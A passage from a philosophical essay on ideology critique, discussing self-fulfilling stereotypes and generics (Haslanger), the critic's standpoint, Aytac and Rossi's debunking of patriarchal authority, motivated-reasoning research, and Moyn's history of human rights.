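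A new partner who reads the consultant's figures has good evidence that the women in this firm are more submissive than the men. The stereotype has become accurate because people acted on it. Buchanan and Levinson describe the same cycle in whole societies, where members of a subordinate group absorb a stereotype, behave as it predicts, and so seem to confirm it.

A stereotype that society has made true is awkward for a critic who wants to show that it is false. The American philosopher Sally Haslanger (2010), in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, accepts that women under male dominance are in fact more submissive than men, and that people living under it are justified in believing so. She compares this with marriage law. Where only a man and a woman can legally marry, it is true that two men cannot marry, and people there have every reason to believe it.

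The debunking argument against the Greeks' gods doesn't work here either, because the new partner's belief depends on the facts. He would not believe that the women back down more often if the consultant had found otherwise. But beliefs like his also help cause the women to back down.

But suppose he also concludes that women are submissive *by nature*. Women whom a firm treats this way would probably learn to back down whether or not they were naturally inclined to. If the consultant would have found much the same figures either way, the figures are not evidence about women's nature, and this second belief has a truth-indifferent origin. The firm's history therefore doesn't undermine the partner's count, but it does mean that the count doesn't support his explanation.

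### How a true generalization suggests a false one

Tommie Shelby, an American philosopher who writes on race, defines an ideology as a widely held, loosely connected set of beliefs and implicit judgments that misrepresent important social realities and thereby create or maintain injustice. He considers racism an ideology about "races", and its central illusion is arguably that races exist at all. Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, quotes Shelby's list of errors typical of ideological thinking, which includes inconsistency, oversimplification, half-truth and neglect of pertinent facts. Shelby could therefore criticize the new partner for leaving out how the firm treats its women, even though the count is right.

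Haslanger's work on language helps explain how such a half-truth misleads. The sentence "women are submissive" doesn't specify whether it is about all women, most women or some. Linguists call such sentences generics, and their truth doesn't depend in any simple way on how many members of the group fit the description. We accept "birds lay eggs" but reject "birds are female", although only female birds lay eggs. We accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of them do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although more than 80% are.

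Haslanger borrows an explanation from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie. Some generics, such as "tigers have stripes", describe what a good example of the kind is like. Others are about something dangerous, and we accept them on the basis of a few cases, as with the mosquitoes. Others, such as "barns are red", only describe what is common.

Haslanger's own claim is about what listeners infer from a generic, not its strict meaning. Unless the context rules it out, someone who says that tigers have stripes suggests that they have them because of what it is to be a tiger. This suggestion is easiest to notice when it is wrong. "Women have noses" is true, but we are tempted to reply that *humans* have noses, because the sentence suggests that noses have something to do with being a woman. "Dobermans have pointy ears" is true of many adult Dobermans, but only because people cropped their ears as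 puppies. Similarly, the generalization about the women in the law firm is true because of how they are treated, not because of what it is to be a woman.

Such suggestions can spread without anyone stating them. Haslanger imagines telling a colleague that she will miss a meeting because she has to pick up her son at the campus daycare. The colleague will assume she has a small child. If he objects that he thought her children were teenagers, she can explain that her son volunteers there. If he says nothing, the assumption becomes part of their common ground, which is what people in a conversation take for granted. In the same way, if nobody objects to "women are submissive", people may start to assume that women are submissive by nature.

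Haslanger therefore recommends denying the sentence, even to somebody who has counted correctly. We sometimes deny a sentence to reject what it suggests. For example, a man who protests, "He's not meeting a woman, he's meeting his wife!" does not doubt that the wife is a woman. Haslanger also doubts that women are generally submissive, which is consistent with her statement that they are more submissive than men under male dominance. If 40 of the firm's women backed down and only 10 of its men, the women would be more submissive than the men, but most of the women would not be submissive.

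Racial stereotypes can be harder to dislodge, because many of them are about danger. As with the sentence about mosquitoes, people may accept "Black people are violent" based on very few cases and still take it to describe what the whole group is disposed to do. Haslanger imagines a man, Bert, who says when challenged that he was only generalizing and meant nothing about anyone's nature. But "some Black people are violent" is too weak to support his sentence, and "all" and "most" are both false. Bert still feels that his sentence expresses some truth, so he may settle on "most". A critic who corrects only his view of Black people's nature leaves him with the false belief that most Black people are violent. According to Buchanan and Levinson, people in the United States defend disproportionate police violence against Black people by treating them as dangerous by nature.

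One objection is that feminists use generics too. If "women are submissive" suggests something about women's nature, "women are oppressed" should suggest that nature meant them to be oppressed. Haslanger's more convincing reply is that the context cancels the suggestion, because people say this in order to complain about how others treat women. (She also considers replying that being a woman really does make oppression likely, so that the suggestion is true, but is not sure that this works.)

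The reply is sensible, but it also shows that a generic need not mislead. Saul's *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* examines the recently popular idea that generics play a special role in perpetuating social injustice. Haslanger grants that people easily slide from "most women are submissive" to "women are submissive", so adding a word like "most" gives little protection. The mistake is to infer what people are like by nature from how they behave under pressure, and people can make it with any kind of sentence.

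### When nobody believes anything false

Suppose the partners agree that the women back down because of how the firm has treated them, not because of their nature. They still give the women research to do, because clients want lawyers who fight and these women don't, whatever the reason. Correcting the partners' mistake about women's nature has not improved the women's careers.

Shelby's definition of ideology may not cover stereotypes that a society makes true, since it requires a misrepresentation. Haslanger thinks ideology includes more than beliefs. She argues that as people grow up, they also absorb concepts, habits, social meanings and a tendency to notice some things rather than others. They may use these without holding a belief that a critic could refute.

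One of her reasons is that the same ideology can influence people on both sides of a disagreement. If two people argue about whether a girl's behavior is "slutty", both accept that the question is sensible. The partners may likewise disagree about which of the women are "difficult" without wondering why they never use the word for a man.

Another reason is that a practice can outlive the beliefs people once used to justify it. Haslanger points out that slavery in the United States gave way to legal segregation, and segregation to a hierarchy that rests on mass incarceration, ghettos and economic exclusion. White Americans' justifications for these arrangements changed a great deal, but Black Americans stayed at the bottom.

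If we explain lasting racial inequality by racist beliefs, we still have to explain why those beliefs last. Haslanger answers that people learn what different races "deserve" from what they see around them, such as toxic waste in poor Black neighborhoods and good schools in white suburbs. These beliefs then guide decisions that maintain the inequality. Such a loop can be stable. People learn the qwerty layout because keyboards have it, and manufacturers keep making qwerty keyboards because people have learned it, even if nobody believes it is the best layout.

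Buchanan and Levinson reply that an ideology's other elements may depend on its beliefs. If a racist stops believing that Black people are inferior, his feelings toward them may change too. Buchanan and Levinson add that someone who thinks of ideology as a set of beliefs can still recommend disruptive protest, since protest can change beliefs.

The disagreement affects what a reformer should try first. If the partners' habits depend on their opinions, telling them the firm's history might be enough. If the habits would survive a change of opinion, the firm also needs to change how it assigns cases. Haslanger sees a place for argument, but she thinks social movements also have to give people new experiences and change the material conditions that sustain old habits. A partner who has watched a woman win three hard cases may find the word "difficult" less natural than before.

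### Why the test includes injustice

Many beliefs are true only because people act on them, and most are harmless. British drivers believe that others will keep left, so they keep left too, which makes the belief true. Haslanger thinks that people could not coordinate without shared meanings and habits of this kind. She calls a network of them a "cultural technē", from the Greek word for a craft or skill, and counts it as an ideology only if it organizes people unjustly or distorts their sense of what is valuable.

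We often can't tell from an idea alone whether it helps to maintain an injustice. In one of her examples, a city has money for six public swimming pools and spaces them evenly across the map, which sounds fair. But most of the city's people live in the southeast, in poor high-rise housing surrounded by cement, while the north is full of large gardens with private pools. Treating every district alike might be fair in another city, so to judge the rule we have to know where people live and what they already have.

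Shelby also needs a moral standard, since many mistaken beliefs oppress nobody. According to Aytac and Rossi (2023), in *Ideology Critique without Morality*, he holds that critics must first identify oppression to know which beliefs to criticize. His standard is John Rawls's theory of justice, which judges a society's institutions by the principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society.

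Aytac and Rossi object that the moral standard may itself be ideological. Haslanger looks for moral knowledge partly among social movements and the people whom a practice harms, but a movement can have its own elite. Aytac and Rossi give the example of an antiracist movement that wealthy members dominate and that therefore focuses on individual wrongdoing and underestimates class. In the law firm, the women lawyers might campaign for more women partners and never mention the women who clean the offices at night. Members of a movement also disagree with each other. Liberal and radical feminists each think only their own side would really free women, so a theorist who wants to learn from feminists has to choose between them or ignore the dispute.

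The other objection is that the moral part of the critique may be redundant. Aytac and Rossi imagine a socialist who argues that exploitation is unjust and that wage labor is exploitation. If people already agree that exploitation is unjust, the socialist only needs to show them how wage labor works, and they can draw the moral conclusion themselves. If she insists on drawing it for them, she seems to distrust their judgment, which fits badly with Haslanger's view that ordinary people's experience is a source of moral knowledge.

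Haslanger answers the worry about standards by arguing that we already have some moral knowledge to start from. In a passage that Aytac and Rossi quote from *Culture and Critique* (2017), she says that there are moral truths, such as that slavery and genocide are wrong. She says people can know some of these simply by being human under good enough conditions, and people directly affected by a practice are likely to know more about what is wrong with it. In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* (2020), she adds that we can recognize an injustice without having a theory of justice. Philosophers test their moral theories against judgments such as "slavery is wrong", so these judgments can't depend on the theories.

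This is persuasive about slavery, but less so about the law firm, where decent people might disagree about whether a firm may give clients the kind of lawyer they want. Haslanger also concedes that people who suffer an injustice may not see it as one. She therefore gives an important role to consciousness raising, in which people come to understand their social circumstances differently, as women did in feminist groups. If a lawyer hears that nine colleagues also have a reputation for being difficult, she may stop blaming her manner for her own.

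A new understanding is not always a better one. Haslanger mentions that in 1974 someone at a meeting between Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, and the heads of the television networks called it a "consciousness-raising session". She holds that consciousness raising justifies a criticism only if it meets certain conditions. Even then, it gives people only a claim that others must consider, and other people's claims may outweigh it.

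*Ideology and Normativity* takes Haslanger's concession further, arguing that because the victims of ideological oppression deny that they are oppressed, we can't tell in advance whose standpoint to trust. Ideology critique therefore needs a political theory of what is right. Aytac and Rossi draw nearly the opposite conclusion and look for a criticism that needs no moral premises and is based instead on how power produces its own justification.

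Haslanger could reply to the charge of redundancy that facts alone cannot settle which concepts we should use. A government's definition of "refugee", for example, determines who may stay in the country. There may be no prior fact about who the refugees are, so we have to ask what a definition would do to people. Aytac and Rossi answer that a concept can also hide facts. They cite the political theorist Carole Pateman, who argued that treating the household as "private" led people to think of civil society as free while husbands ruled their wives at home. We can criticize that use of the word for concealing husbands' power, without making a moral argument.

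The charge of redundancy is fair when people share a moral judgment and lack only the facts. A partner who already believes in equal chances may just need a list of who got which cases. But someone had to suspect an injustice before anyone thought to compile that list. And even when everyone agrees that the result is unfair, a critic can still contribute by explaining what keeps producing it.

### How a critic can see what others miss

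The firm's critic grew up in the same society as the partners and probably heard the same jokes, so if that upbringing distorted their view of women, it may have distorted hers too.

Karl Mannheim gave this problem its classic form in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). Marxists had explained their opponents' ideas by the opponents' class position, and Mannheim pointed out that the opponents could explain Marxism the same way. An honest critic therefore has to apply the method to herself, and her criticism then looks like the product of one more social position. Mannheim put his hopes in intellectuals, who come from various classes and share an education that exposes them to conflicting outlooks. He thought they could compare these partial views and combine what was sound in them. He claimed only that they were less attached than others to a single place in society, not that they stood outside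 it.

Education probably does not free them enough. In 1929 most professors were men, and a synthesis of their outlooks could still have missed what secretaries knew. But the problem is less hopeless than it sounds, since distrusting every belief that depends on upbringing is self-defeating. The critic can accept that her views have social causes and ask whether any of these causes is likely to have misled her about this firm.

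Buchanan and Levinson divide the problem into three challenges. If ideology distorts people's view of their society, why can the critic see this when most people can't? How does she know her own claims about the ideology are not distorted? And if ideology has influenced the methods people use to judge what is objective, how can she establish that anything is objectively true of her society, for instance that it is unjust? They also ask whether critics who think they see further than others will feel entitled to make other people's decisions for them.

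The philosopher Robin Celikates answers that the critic does not need a privileged standpoint. People routinely criticize one another's moral views by pointing out that a supposedly universal principle serves somebody's interests, that someone arranged the evidence, or that a person's situation kept her from seeing the point. An ideology critic does the same, only more consistently and with better information. The partners would not take seriously a job applicant whose only reference came from his mother. The critic can ask the partners to apply the same standard to the men's reputation for toughness, which comes from the partners who gave the men the tough cases.

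On this view, the critic sees more than the partners because she has spent longer looking, and they can check her work. But Buchanan and Levinson find this answer unsatisfactory for two reasons. First, ideology may have distorted the ordinary practices of justification themselves. If the partners give less weight to a complaint when it comes from a woman, applying the same standards more carefully will not make the result fairer. Second, even flawless reasoning leads to false conclusions if ideology has corrupted the facts it starts from.

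Haslanger largely agrees with Celikates but shares the first of these worries, because people learn what counts as a good reason by taking part in a practice. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport and then thinks being tired is a good enough reason to stay in bed hasn't understood promising. In the firm, people may accept "the client would prefer a man" as a reason in much the same unreflective way.

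She also suggests how people can get beyond such reasons without leaving their society. Everyone takes part in more than one practice. Women who work both at home and in an office often notice that people expect different things of them in each place, and that each place could be improved by borrowing from the other. A lawyer who spends her weekends confronting landlords for a tenants' association has grounds to doubt her colleagues' opinion that she can't negotiate. She needs no special faculty to see through that opinion, because she has experience that they lack.

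Buchanan and Levinson think the most promising approach is to study people who saw through the beliefs of their time. Their example is the first members of the British movement against slavery, who condemned it while most of their society, influenced by racist ideas, saw nothing wrong. Drawing on Buchanan's earlier research, they call such people "moral pioneers" and find that three conditions tend to recur. The pioneers could find new partners to cooperate with, so they could risk losing their old ones. They had enough social standing for others to listen to them. And being moral mattered greatly to how they saw themselves, so once they changed their minds about what morality required, they were strongly motivated to act. The Quakers, who made up nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee in 1787, seem to fit the first condition well, because they could fall out with their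 neighbors and still trade, marry and worship among themselves.

These conditions explain why people dared to speak and why others listened, but they explain less well how the pioneers came to see that slavery was wrong. Buchanan and Levinson note that moral pioneers tend to be privileged, whereas Haslanger expects the people whom a practice harms to understand it best. Both may be right. Enslaved Africans already knew that slavery was an outrage, but Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, still needed an audience for what he knew. He published an account of his enslavement in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it, and people with more standing could help him reach readers and listeners.

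The abolitionists show that members of a society can see through its beliefs, but their example is less help to a critic who wants to know whether she is doing so herself. We call them pioneers because we agree with them. To say how reliable such critics are, we would also have to count the people who were just as sincere and well placed but whose unpopular moral views turned out to be mistaken. In 1787 the abolitionists could not appeal to the judgment of later generations, so they had to persuade people by ordinary means. Thomas Clarkson, one of the committee's founders, for example, went round the docks at Bristol and Liverpool asking sailors what they had seen on the slave ships.

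## Patriarchal authority: when power produces the belief that justifies it

In much of the Middle East and North Africa, a woman can vote, take a degree and work for the government, but family law still places her under the protection, or control, of her male relatives. The historian Hisham Sharabi described this mixture of a modernizing state and an older family order in his 1988 book *Neopatriarchy*. Under neopatriarchy, men have authority over women and the old have authority over the young, and rulers present themselves as fathers of the nation.

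Aytac and Rossi use this case to show how a critic could object to a belief without first deciding what is just, whereas the critic of the law firm needed some moral knowledge to start from. Aytac and Rossi's critic asks whether the people whom a belief puts in charge are also the people who got everyone to hold it. If they are, their power is self-justifying, meaning that it produces the beliefs that justify it. This resembles Williams's principle about coerced acceptance, but Aytac and Rossi object to such power because it makes people's beliefs unreliable, not because it makes people unfree.

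They call their approach radical realism. Realists in political theory complain that their colleagues treat politics as a branch of applied ethics. Critics replied that realists tend to end up accepting the existing order, and Prinz and Rossi proposed ideology critique to avoid this. Magaña (2025) describes the writers who followed as combining the realists' distrust of moral philosophy with the ideology critics' interest in how beliefs help sustain unjust arrangements.

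### What the case rests on

Aytac and Rossi collected no data of their own. They draw on other people's studies to describe two loops.

In the first loop, the state maintains the values its leaders appeal to. Governments keep conservative family laws, which weaken women at home and in the labor market, and keep feminist demands off the agenda. Leaders then use the language of the family to justify how they govern. Meral Ugur-Cinar studied the speeches of Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and found that he portrayed protesters as unruly women and youngsters who ignored the rules for people in their position, and described his relationship with his voters as a family tie.

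The second loop is inside the family. Children learn from their fathers and grandfathers to respect fathers and grandfathers, and later teach their own children the same. Sharabi thought this early training helped explain why people in these societies obey other authorities so readily. Aytac and Rossi also cite a study from Bangladesh on how violence between partners passes from one generation to the next, and a study using British data on how parents pass on their views of gender roles.

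Ugur-Cinar's work shows that a leader talks like a father, but not that voters accept his rule because he does. The evidence from Bangladesh and Britain comes from outside the region. Even if children in the region resemble their parents, their fathers' power need not be the cause, since egalitarian parents can pass on their views too. To show that hierarchy matters, a researcher would have to find that strict families pass on belief in paternal authority more successfully than relaxed families pass on their own beliefs. Aytac and Rossi admit they don't know whether state power is the only thing maintaining these norms. They say they chose the case to demonstrate their method, and that other ideology critics would probably judge it the same way.

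Changes in the law would allow a better test. In 2004, for example, Morocco removed a wife's duty to obey her husband from its family code. If such laws maintain deference, Moroccans who grew up after the reform should defer less than those who grew up just before it, and the difference should be larger than between the same age groups in a similar country that kept its old law. This result would still not be conclusive, because attitudes may already have been changing when the reform passed.

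People may also defer to authority without believing it is justified. According to research that Aytac and Rossi cite, workers with insecure jobs often submit to religious leaders and relatives who offer them protection in return. A young man without a contract who always agrees with his uncle may think his uncle knows best, or may only think his uncle has a contact at the port who could help him find work.

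### The argument step by step

Aytac and Rossi state their argument for any two groups, A and B. In the neopatriarchal family, A is the fathers and elders, and B is everyone under them.

1. A has considerably more power than B, including power over B.
2. A holds a belief that justifies this arrangement, such as "father has everyone's best interests at heart".
3. People tend to reason toward conclusions that suit their own group, so A probably holds this belief partly because it wants to keep its position.
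4. A's power lets it spread the belief to B and shield it from challenge. Members of B may then spread it further, as when a mother teaches it to her daughters.
5. The belief is therefore unwarranted, however many people share it.

The third step applies to everyone, so daughters may also be biased about how much freedom they should have. The fourth step matters because fathers can get their biased view accepted, while daughters usually can't. Aytac and Rossi claim only that open disagreement would remove some of the worst distortions, not that a more equal society would arrive at the truth.

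The number of people who believe that fathers ought to rule adds little evidence that they should, as with belief in God in the earlier arithmetic. A father would probably teach this almost as often if it were false as if it were true, so his teaching it is very weak evidence. His wife and six children add no further evidence if they are all repeating what he told them.

Aytac and Rossi conclude that we should debunk a belief if and only if it meets two conditions. First, hierarchical power explains why the belief is widespread. Second, the belief's persistence helps preserve the social order that depends on this power. The belief that families should stick together may help preserve patriarchy, but if it is just as common where fathers have little power, it fails the first condition. A grandfather's recipe for lentil soup may be popular because of his authority, but it fails the second condition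 because its popularity doesn't help preserve the social order.

The second condition is hard to establish, for the same reason as in the factory. If the young man would obey his uncle anyway because he needs work, his beliefs about his uncle may not be preserving anything. Rossi (2025), in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, suggests that even then we can learn from a belief's history who is powerful. In some countries, the ideal of the male-breadwinner family may survive from an earlier order without any powerful group still promoting it, whereas in neopatriarchal countries ruling elites promote the patriarchal family. Rossi concedes that this use of genealogy needs further research into how a group's power makes its beliefs widespread.

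Neither condition mentions bias, and scholars disagree about how much the argument depends on it. Kreutz, in *Radical Realism and the Motivated Reasoning Connection*, discusses Rebecca Clark's example of a powerful group that deliberately lies to a weaker one about its right to rule. The liars know the truth, so their reasoning is not biased, but something is clearly wrong with the belief they spread. Kreutz answers that exposing such blatant deceit does not require ideology critique. Kreutz holds that the real fault is circularity, and that bias is objectionable because it produces circular justifications.

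But circularity can't be the whole explanation, because we also use memory to check whether memory is reliable, and nobody thinks this discredits everything we remember. Aytac and Rossi separate harmless circles from harmful ones by whether we have reason to distrust the source. The biased father and the deliberate liar would both have taught the belief whether or not it was true. Its origin is therefore truth-indifferent, like that of the Greeks' picture of their gods, but the people who teach this belief also benefit from it and can punish those who question it.

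### The monarchist and the mathematics teacher

Aytac and Rossi deny that they commit the genetic fallacy, because they judge the social process that made a belief common, not its content. One person may support absolute monarchy because she was indoctrinated as a child, and another because she found Hobbes's *Leviathan* convincing. Exposing the indoctrination discredits the first person's belief but not the second's. Similarly, if critics debunk "father has everyone's best interests at heart", that belief can no longer justify paternal authority, but some other reason still might.

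They go further and say that debunking gives us "a conclusive reason to reject" the belief. This seems too strong if independent reasons might still support its content. We do have a conclusive reason to stop counting the belief's popularity in its favor. They are more careful about institutions, saying that debunking gives us some reason to withdraw support from them, at least until somebody offers a better justification.

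Clark also worries that people can easily escape the criticism by pointing to another justification that isn't circular. Rossi replies that other reasons may be available but do little to explain why these beliefs are so widespread. That is a claim about why people hold the beliefs, and the workers with insecure jobs are evidence against it. A man whose relatives found him work and paid his hospital bill has seen for himself what family authority can do. He might prefer a contract and public insurance, but this reason for believing in family authority didn't come from his father's lessons.

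A mathematics teacher also has power over her pupils, and they believe Pythagoras's theorem because of her. Her authority passes the test for two reasons. The theorem has no bearing on who should be in charge of the classroom, so even a teacher who overrates her own position has no motive to get it wrong. And if she teaches well, the pupils can check the theorem themselves, as the farmer could check his long division. Aytac and Rossi think there is "something fishy" about a teacher who relies more on her authority than on showing how to solve problems.

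Patients can rarely check a doctor's reasoning, but they can compare doctors' results with those of faith healers. But the test applies to particular beliefs rather than to whole professions. If a medical association persuaded the public that only doctors can judge doctors, and this protected its members from lawsuits, that belief would be as suspect as the father's.

### Do people believe what suits them?

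The third step of the argument is a psychological claim. Aytac and Rossi support it with the legal scholar Dan Kahan's summary of research on politically motivated reasoning, in which people assess information so that it fits their group's position.

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies about the death penalty, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and said that reading both had strengthened its opinion.

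In a 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues showed 202 Americans the same video of a demonstration. They told half the viewers that the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that the protesters were opposing the military's ban on openly gay soldiers. Whether viewers thought the protesters had obstructed and threatened people depended on the viewers' own outlook and on which cause they thought the protest was about.

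A later experiment by Kahan and colleagues, published in 2017, tested whether 1,111 Americans could interpret a table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. A smaller proportion of users got better (75% compared with 84%), though the cream can look successful because more users got better in total. Other participants saw the same figures as data about crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Among people who were good with numbers, those whose politics fitted the correct answer about the ban were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics fitted the wrong one. Among people who were worse with numbers, the difference was about 25 points.

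Later work supports the general tendency better than it supports this last comparison. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found a modest bias of similar size in liberals and conservatives (a correlation of about 0.25). But when Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the table in 2021, they found no convincing evidence that people who are better with numbers are more biased.

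In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a more basic problem: many of these experiments can't separate what people *want* to be true from what they already *believe*. Suppose half of all studies are sound and always get the right answer, while the other half are worthless and give either answer at random. Someone who is already 90% sure that executions deter murder should think a study is about 64% likely to be sound if it agrees with her, but only about 17% likely if it disagrees. She would then look just like the students in the 1979 experiment, even if she had no preference about which answer was true.

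An older experiment on bargaining avoids this problem. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the injured man sought $100,000. They randomly assigned one member of each pair to argue for him and the other to argue for the defendant. Those arguing for him predicted that the judge would award about $14,500 more than their opponents predicted, and thought a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. In a related experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle if they knew their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% if they learned them afterwards. Because the participants' interests were assigned at random, their earlier beliefs can't explain why the two sides disagreed.

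This resembles a father judging his own authority more than an argument about gun control does. It supports the claim that having a stake in a question affects how people judge it, but it doesn't show how much of a father's belief comes from his stake. People with a bias of $14,500 in a $100,000 case could still be paying a good deal of attention to the evidence. Rossi now treats motivated reasoning as only one of several ways power can distort beliefs; others include control of information and pressure to conform. This makes the theory less dependent on Kahan's experiments, but a critic who relies on another mechanism needs evidence for it in each case.

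### Is suspicion enough?

Sleat (2025), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, objects that the argument shows at most that a belief is suspicious. A group may benefit from a belief without holding it for that reason. If fathers gain from the belief that children need discipline, we should examine their evidence more carefully, but it doesn't follow that nobody is justified in believing it.

Rossi answers with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If biased reasoning that power protects from criticism usually produces false beliefs, then the beliefs it produces are unjustified even when they happen to be true. On this view, good evidence that the process is unreliable is enough to remove a belief's justification.

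This helps only if we know that the process is unreliable, and to know that, we seem to need to know which of the beliefs it produces are false. "Fathers ought to rule" is partly a moral claim, and radical realists wanted to avoid judging those. They could look for contradictions instead. Kings, generals, clerics and party leaders have each taught that theirs is the only rightful kind of government. At most one of them can be correct, so believing whoever is in power is an unreliable way to find out who should be. This argument needs no moral premise, but it works less well for families, because two fathers who each claim to be the rightful head of their own household don't contradict each other. There, a critic may do better to check the factual claims fathers make to support their authority, for example that their wives can't manage money.

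Sleat also argues that when we call someone's reasoning motivated, we imply that the resulting belief is false. We say it of parents who refuse to believe that their child takes drugs despite plain evidence. Sleat asks what evidence Turkish politicians overlooked when they called protesters unruly. There is no agreed account of what counts as a mistake in a value judgment like this.

But a motivated belief can be true, like one of Freud's illusions. Parents who refuse to look in their son's room because they can't bear to find drugs there are reasoning badly even if there are none. The experiment with the protest video suggests how a researcher could detect bias in a judgment such as "unruly" without deciding whether it is correct. She could show officials the same crowd with government banners and with opposition banners. If only the opposition's supporters look unruly to them, the officials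 are judging by something other than behavior. This method would not detect bias in a ruler who thinks every crowd is unruly.

### Criticism without morality

In *Ideology and Suffering*, Ulrich (2025) compares radical realism with the work of Theodor Adorno, a leading member of the Frankfurt School, and questions whether critics should give up moral ideas. One of Ulrich's objections is that radical realists struggle to explain the interests that make them object to self-justifying power. A concern for accuracy alone would not explain why they focus on it, since many other beliefs, such as those of astrology, are also poorly supported.

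Aytac and Rossi partly answer this with a distinction much like Reichenbach's between discovery and justification. Someone may study patriarchy because she hates it and still establish by ordinary evidence how fathers spread belief in their authority. Her motive doesn't discredit her findings, but the distinction doesn't explain why those findings matter more than others. To explain that, she probably needs to say that patriarchal power harms people. Aytac and Rossi allow moral criticism to accompany their own.

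Ulrich also objects that radical realists can't easily criticize ideologies that distort moral concepts to justify senseless suffering. For example, a father who beats his daughter for talking to a boy might call this protecting her. A radical realist can point out that she learned this use of "protect" from him. But even if she had learned it from someone with no power over her, the beating would not protect her. To explain what is wrong with calling it protection, we have to say what protection is for, which is hard to do without moral ideas.

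Sleat adds that anti-moralism is itself an ethical stance and that people have also fought over who counts as an expert and what counts as a fact. Aytac and Rossi accept that power influences standards of evidence, but claim that it influences moral standards more, because rulers depend more directly on people's ideas of duty and obedience. This seems plausible for family honor, but less so for a government that controls the country's statistics office.

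### Does every society fail the test?

Every hierarchical society has beliefs that justify the position of the people at the top, who always have an interest in spreading them. Sleat concludes that the ideology of every such society fails the test simply because it justifies a hierarchy.

Suppose a democracy teaches all its children that elections are the right way to choose a government. The elected government pays the teachers, most citizens believe in elections because they were taught to at school, and the government would be in trouble if they stopped believing in them. The belief seems to meet both conditions. Aytac and Rossi accept that their test may condemn beliefs behind many states, corporations and families, and they consider this an advantage.

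The test does not condemn lessons about honesty, or about girls being as good at mathematics as boys, because these don't justify the power of whoever is in charge of teaching them. Aytac and Rossi also grant that every society needs some hierarchy to bring up its children, and they are suspicious only of hierarchy beyond this baseline. They don't claim to know where the baseline is, but they argue that the steeper a hierarchy is, the more the people at the top stand to lose, and the more likely they are to exaggerate how necessary it is. More equal families also raise children, which suggests that the neopatriarchal family is more hierarchical than it has to be. However, the baseline may differ from place to place. For example, a family in Oslo can do without a powerful grandfather partly because the state pays pensions.

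Societies also differ in how freely people can challenge what they learned. Pupils in the democracy can read opposition newspapers, and they have probably seen a government lose an election and leave office. Aytac and Rossi reply that such rights are less effective against informal power. For example, a young woman who is free to vote against the president may not be free to contradict her grandfather.

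Rossi denies that a theory is worse for providing an argument, all else being equal, against most hierarchies, and calls this a political disagreement with Sleat. Rossi is right that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute an argument. But we learn little from a test that nearly every society fails unless it also measures how badly each one fails. Aytac and Rossi say that the more a belief depends on self-justifying power, the greater the risk of distortion, although they also want a yes-or-no verdict. Used as a matter of degree, the test would count less against belief in elections than against belief in a president as the nation's father, because citizens have more chances to find out whether elections work.

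Like the royalist who wanted to keep the farmer ignorant, Sleat also asks whether politics might sometimes need people to hold beliefs they aren't justified in holding. Aytac and Rossi answer that the idea of a socially useful belief is often itself ideology, especially when elites with an interest in the existing order promote it. That is a reason to examine claims that a belief is useful carefully, though some may be correct.

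None of this settles whether the people under patriarchal authority endorse it. Aytac and Rossi set that question aside because they judge how a belief became common, not what each believer would say on reflection. They mention that Islamic feminists judge institutions such as the family quite differently from other feminists. A woman might know how her father and the state taught her to value a family in which the father makes the final decisions, reject much of what they told her, and still want such a family for carefully considered religious reasons. To find out, someone would have to ask her without her father present.

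## Human rights and Christian morality: criticizing what a value does, not whether it is true

Aytac and Rossi object to patriarchal authority because people have poor grounds for believing in it. A critic can also ignore the grounds for a value and object to what happens when people hold it. The historian Samuel Moyn criticizes human rights in this way, without denying that torture violates them.

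### Moyn's history

In *The Last Utopia: Human Rights in History* (2010), Moyn argues that the international human rights movement dates only from the 1970s, although many people think of human rights as an old ideal that triumphed in the 1940s as the world's response to the Holocaust. The United Nations proclaimed its Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but few people took it up. In 1968, the UN marked the declaration's twentieth anniversary with a conference in Tehran, where the shah of Iran, a dictator, credited the ancient Persians with discovering human rights. Students and workers were rebelling that year from Paris to Berkeley, and Moyn finds that none of them described the world they wanted in terms of human rights. In 1977, Amnesty International won the Nobel Peace Prize, President Jimmy Carter cited human rights as a guide to American foreign policy, and the *New York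 Times* printed the phrase nearly five times as often as in any earlier year.

Moyn attributes this change mainly to the collapse of rival ideals. People who had lost faith in communism or national liberation could turn to a cause presented as apolitical. But the cause soon became political. Moyn writes that under Ronald Reagan the American government made human rights part of "democracy promotion", and early neoconservatives argued that this required unrelenting opposition to communist governments but a friendly attitude toward right-wing dictators.

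Other historians dispute Moyn's dates for the rise of human rights. A reviewer in The New Republic, who had written two books on the subject, found his revisions unconvincing and the older histories more solid. If human rights did become important earlier, Moyn's explanation of their rise is much weaker, but Reagan's officials could still have misused them in the 1980s.

Moyn's other complaint is about inequality. In *Are human rights enough?* (2017), he imagines a modern Croesus who owns everything in the world. Croesus hates torture, would never allow a police state, and gives everybody food, health care and even vacations. Moyn thinks Croesus could satisfy the Universal Declaration completely, because it guarantees a minimum for the poor without limiting how much the rich can own. He also observes that the human rights movement grew in the same decades that governments gave up trying to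 limit inequality.

This complaint has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger one, which Srinivasan attributes to Moyn, human rights talk lets powerful people keep dominating others while appearing to serve justice, and this partly explains why it has been so successful. That explanation needs a mechanism, as does the claim that workers think their wages are fair because this belief keeps capitalism going. Moyn is more cautious in his own essay. He rejects "conspiratorial accounts" and calls human rights a "powerless companion" of free-market policies, which changed the world while the human rights movement did little to resist them.

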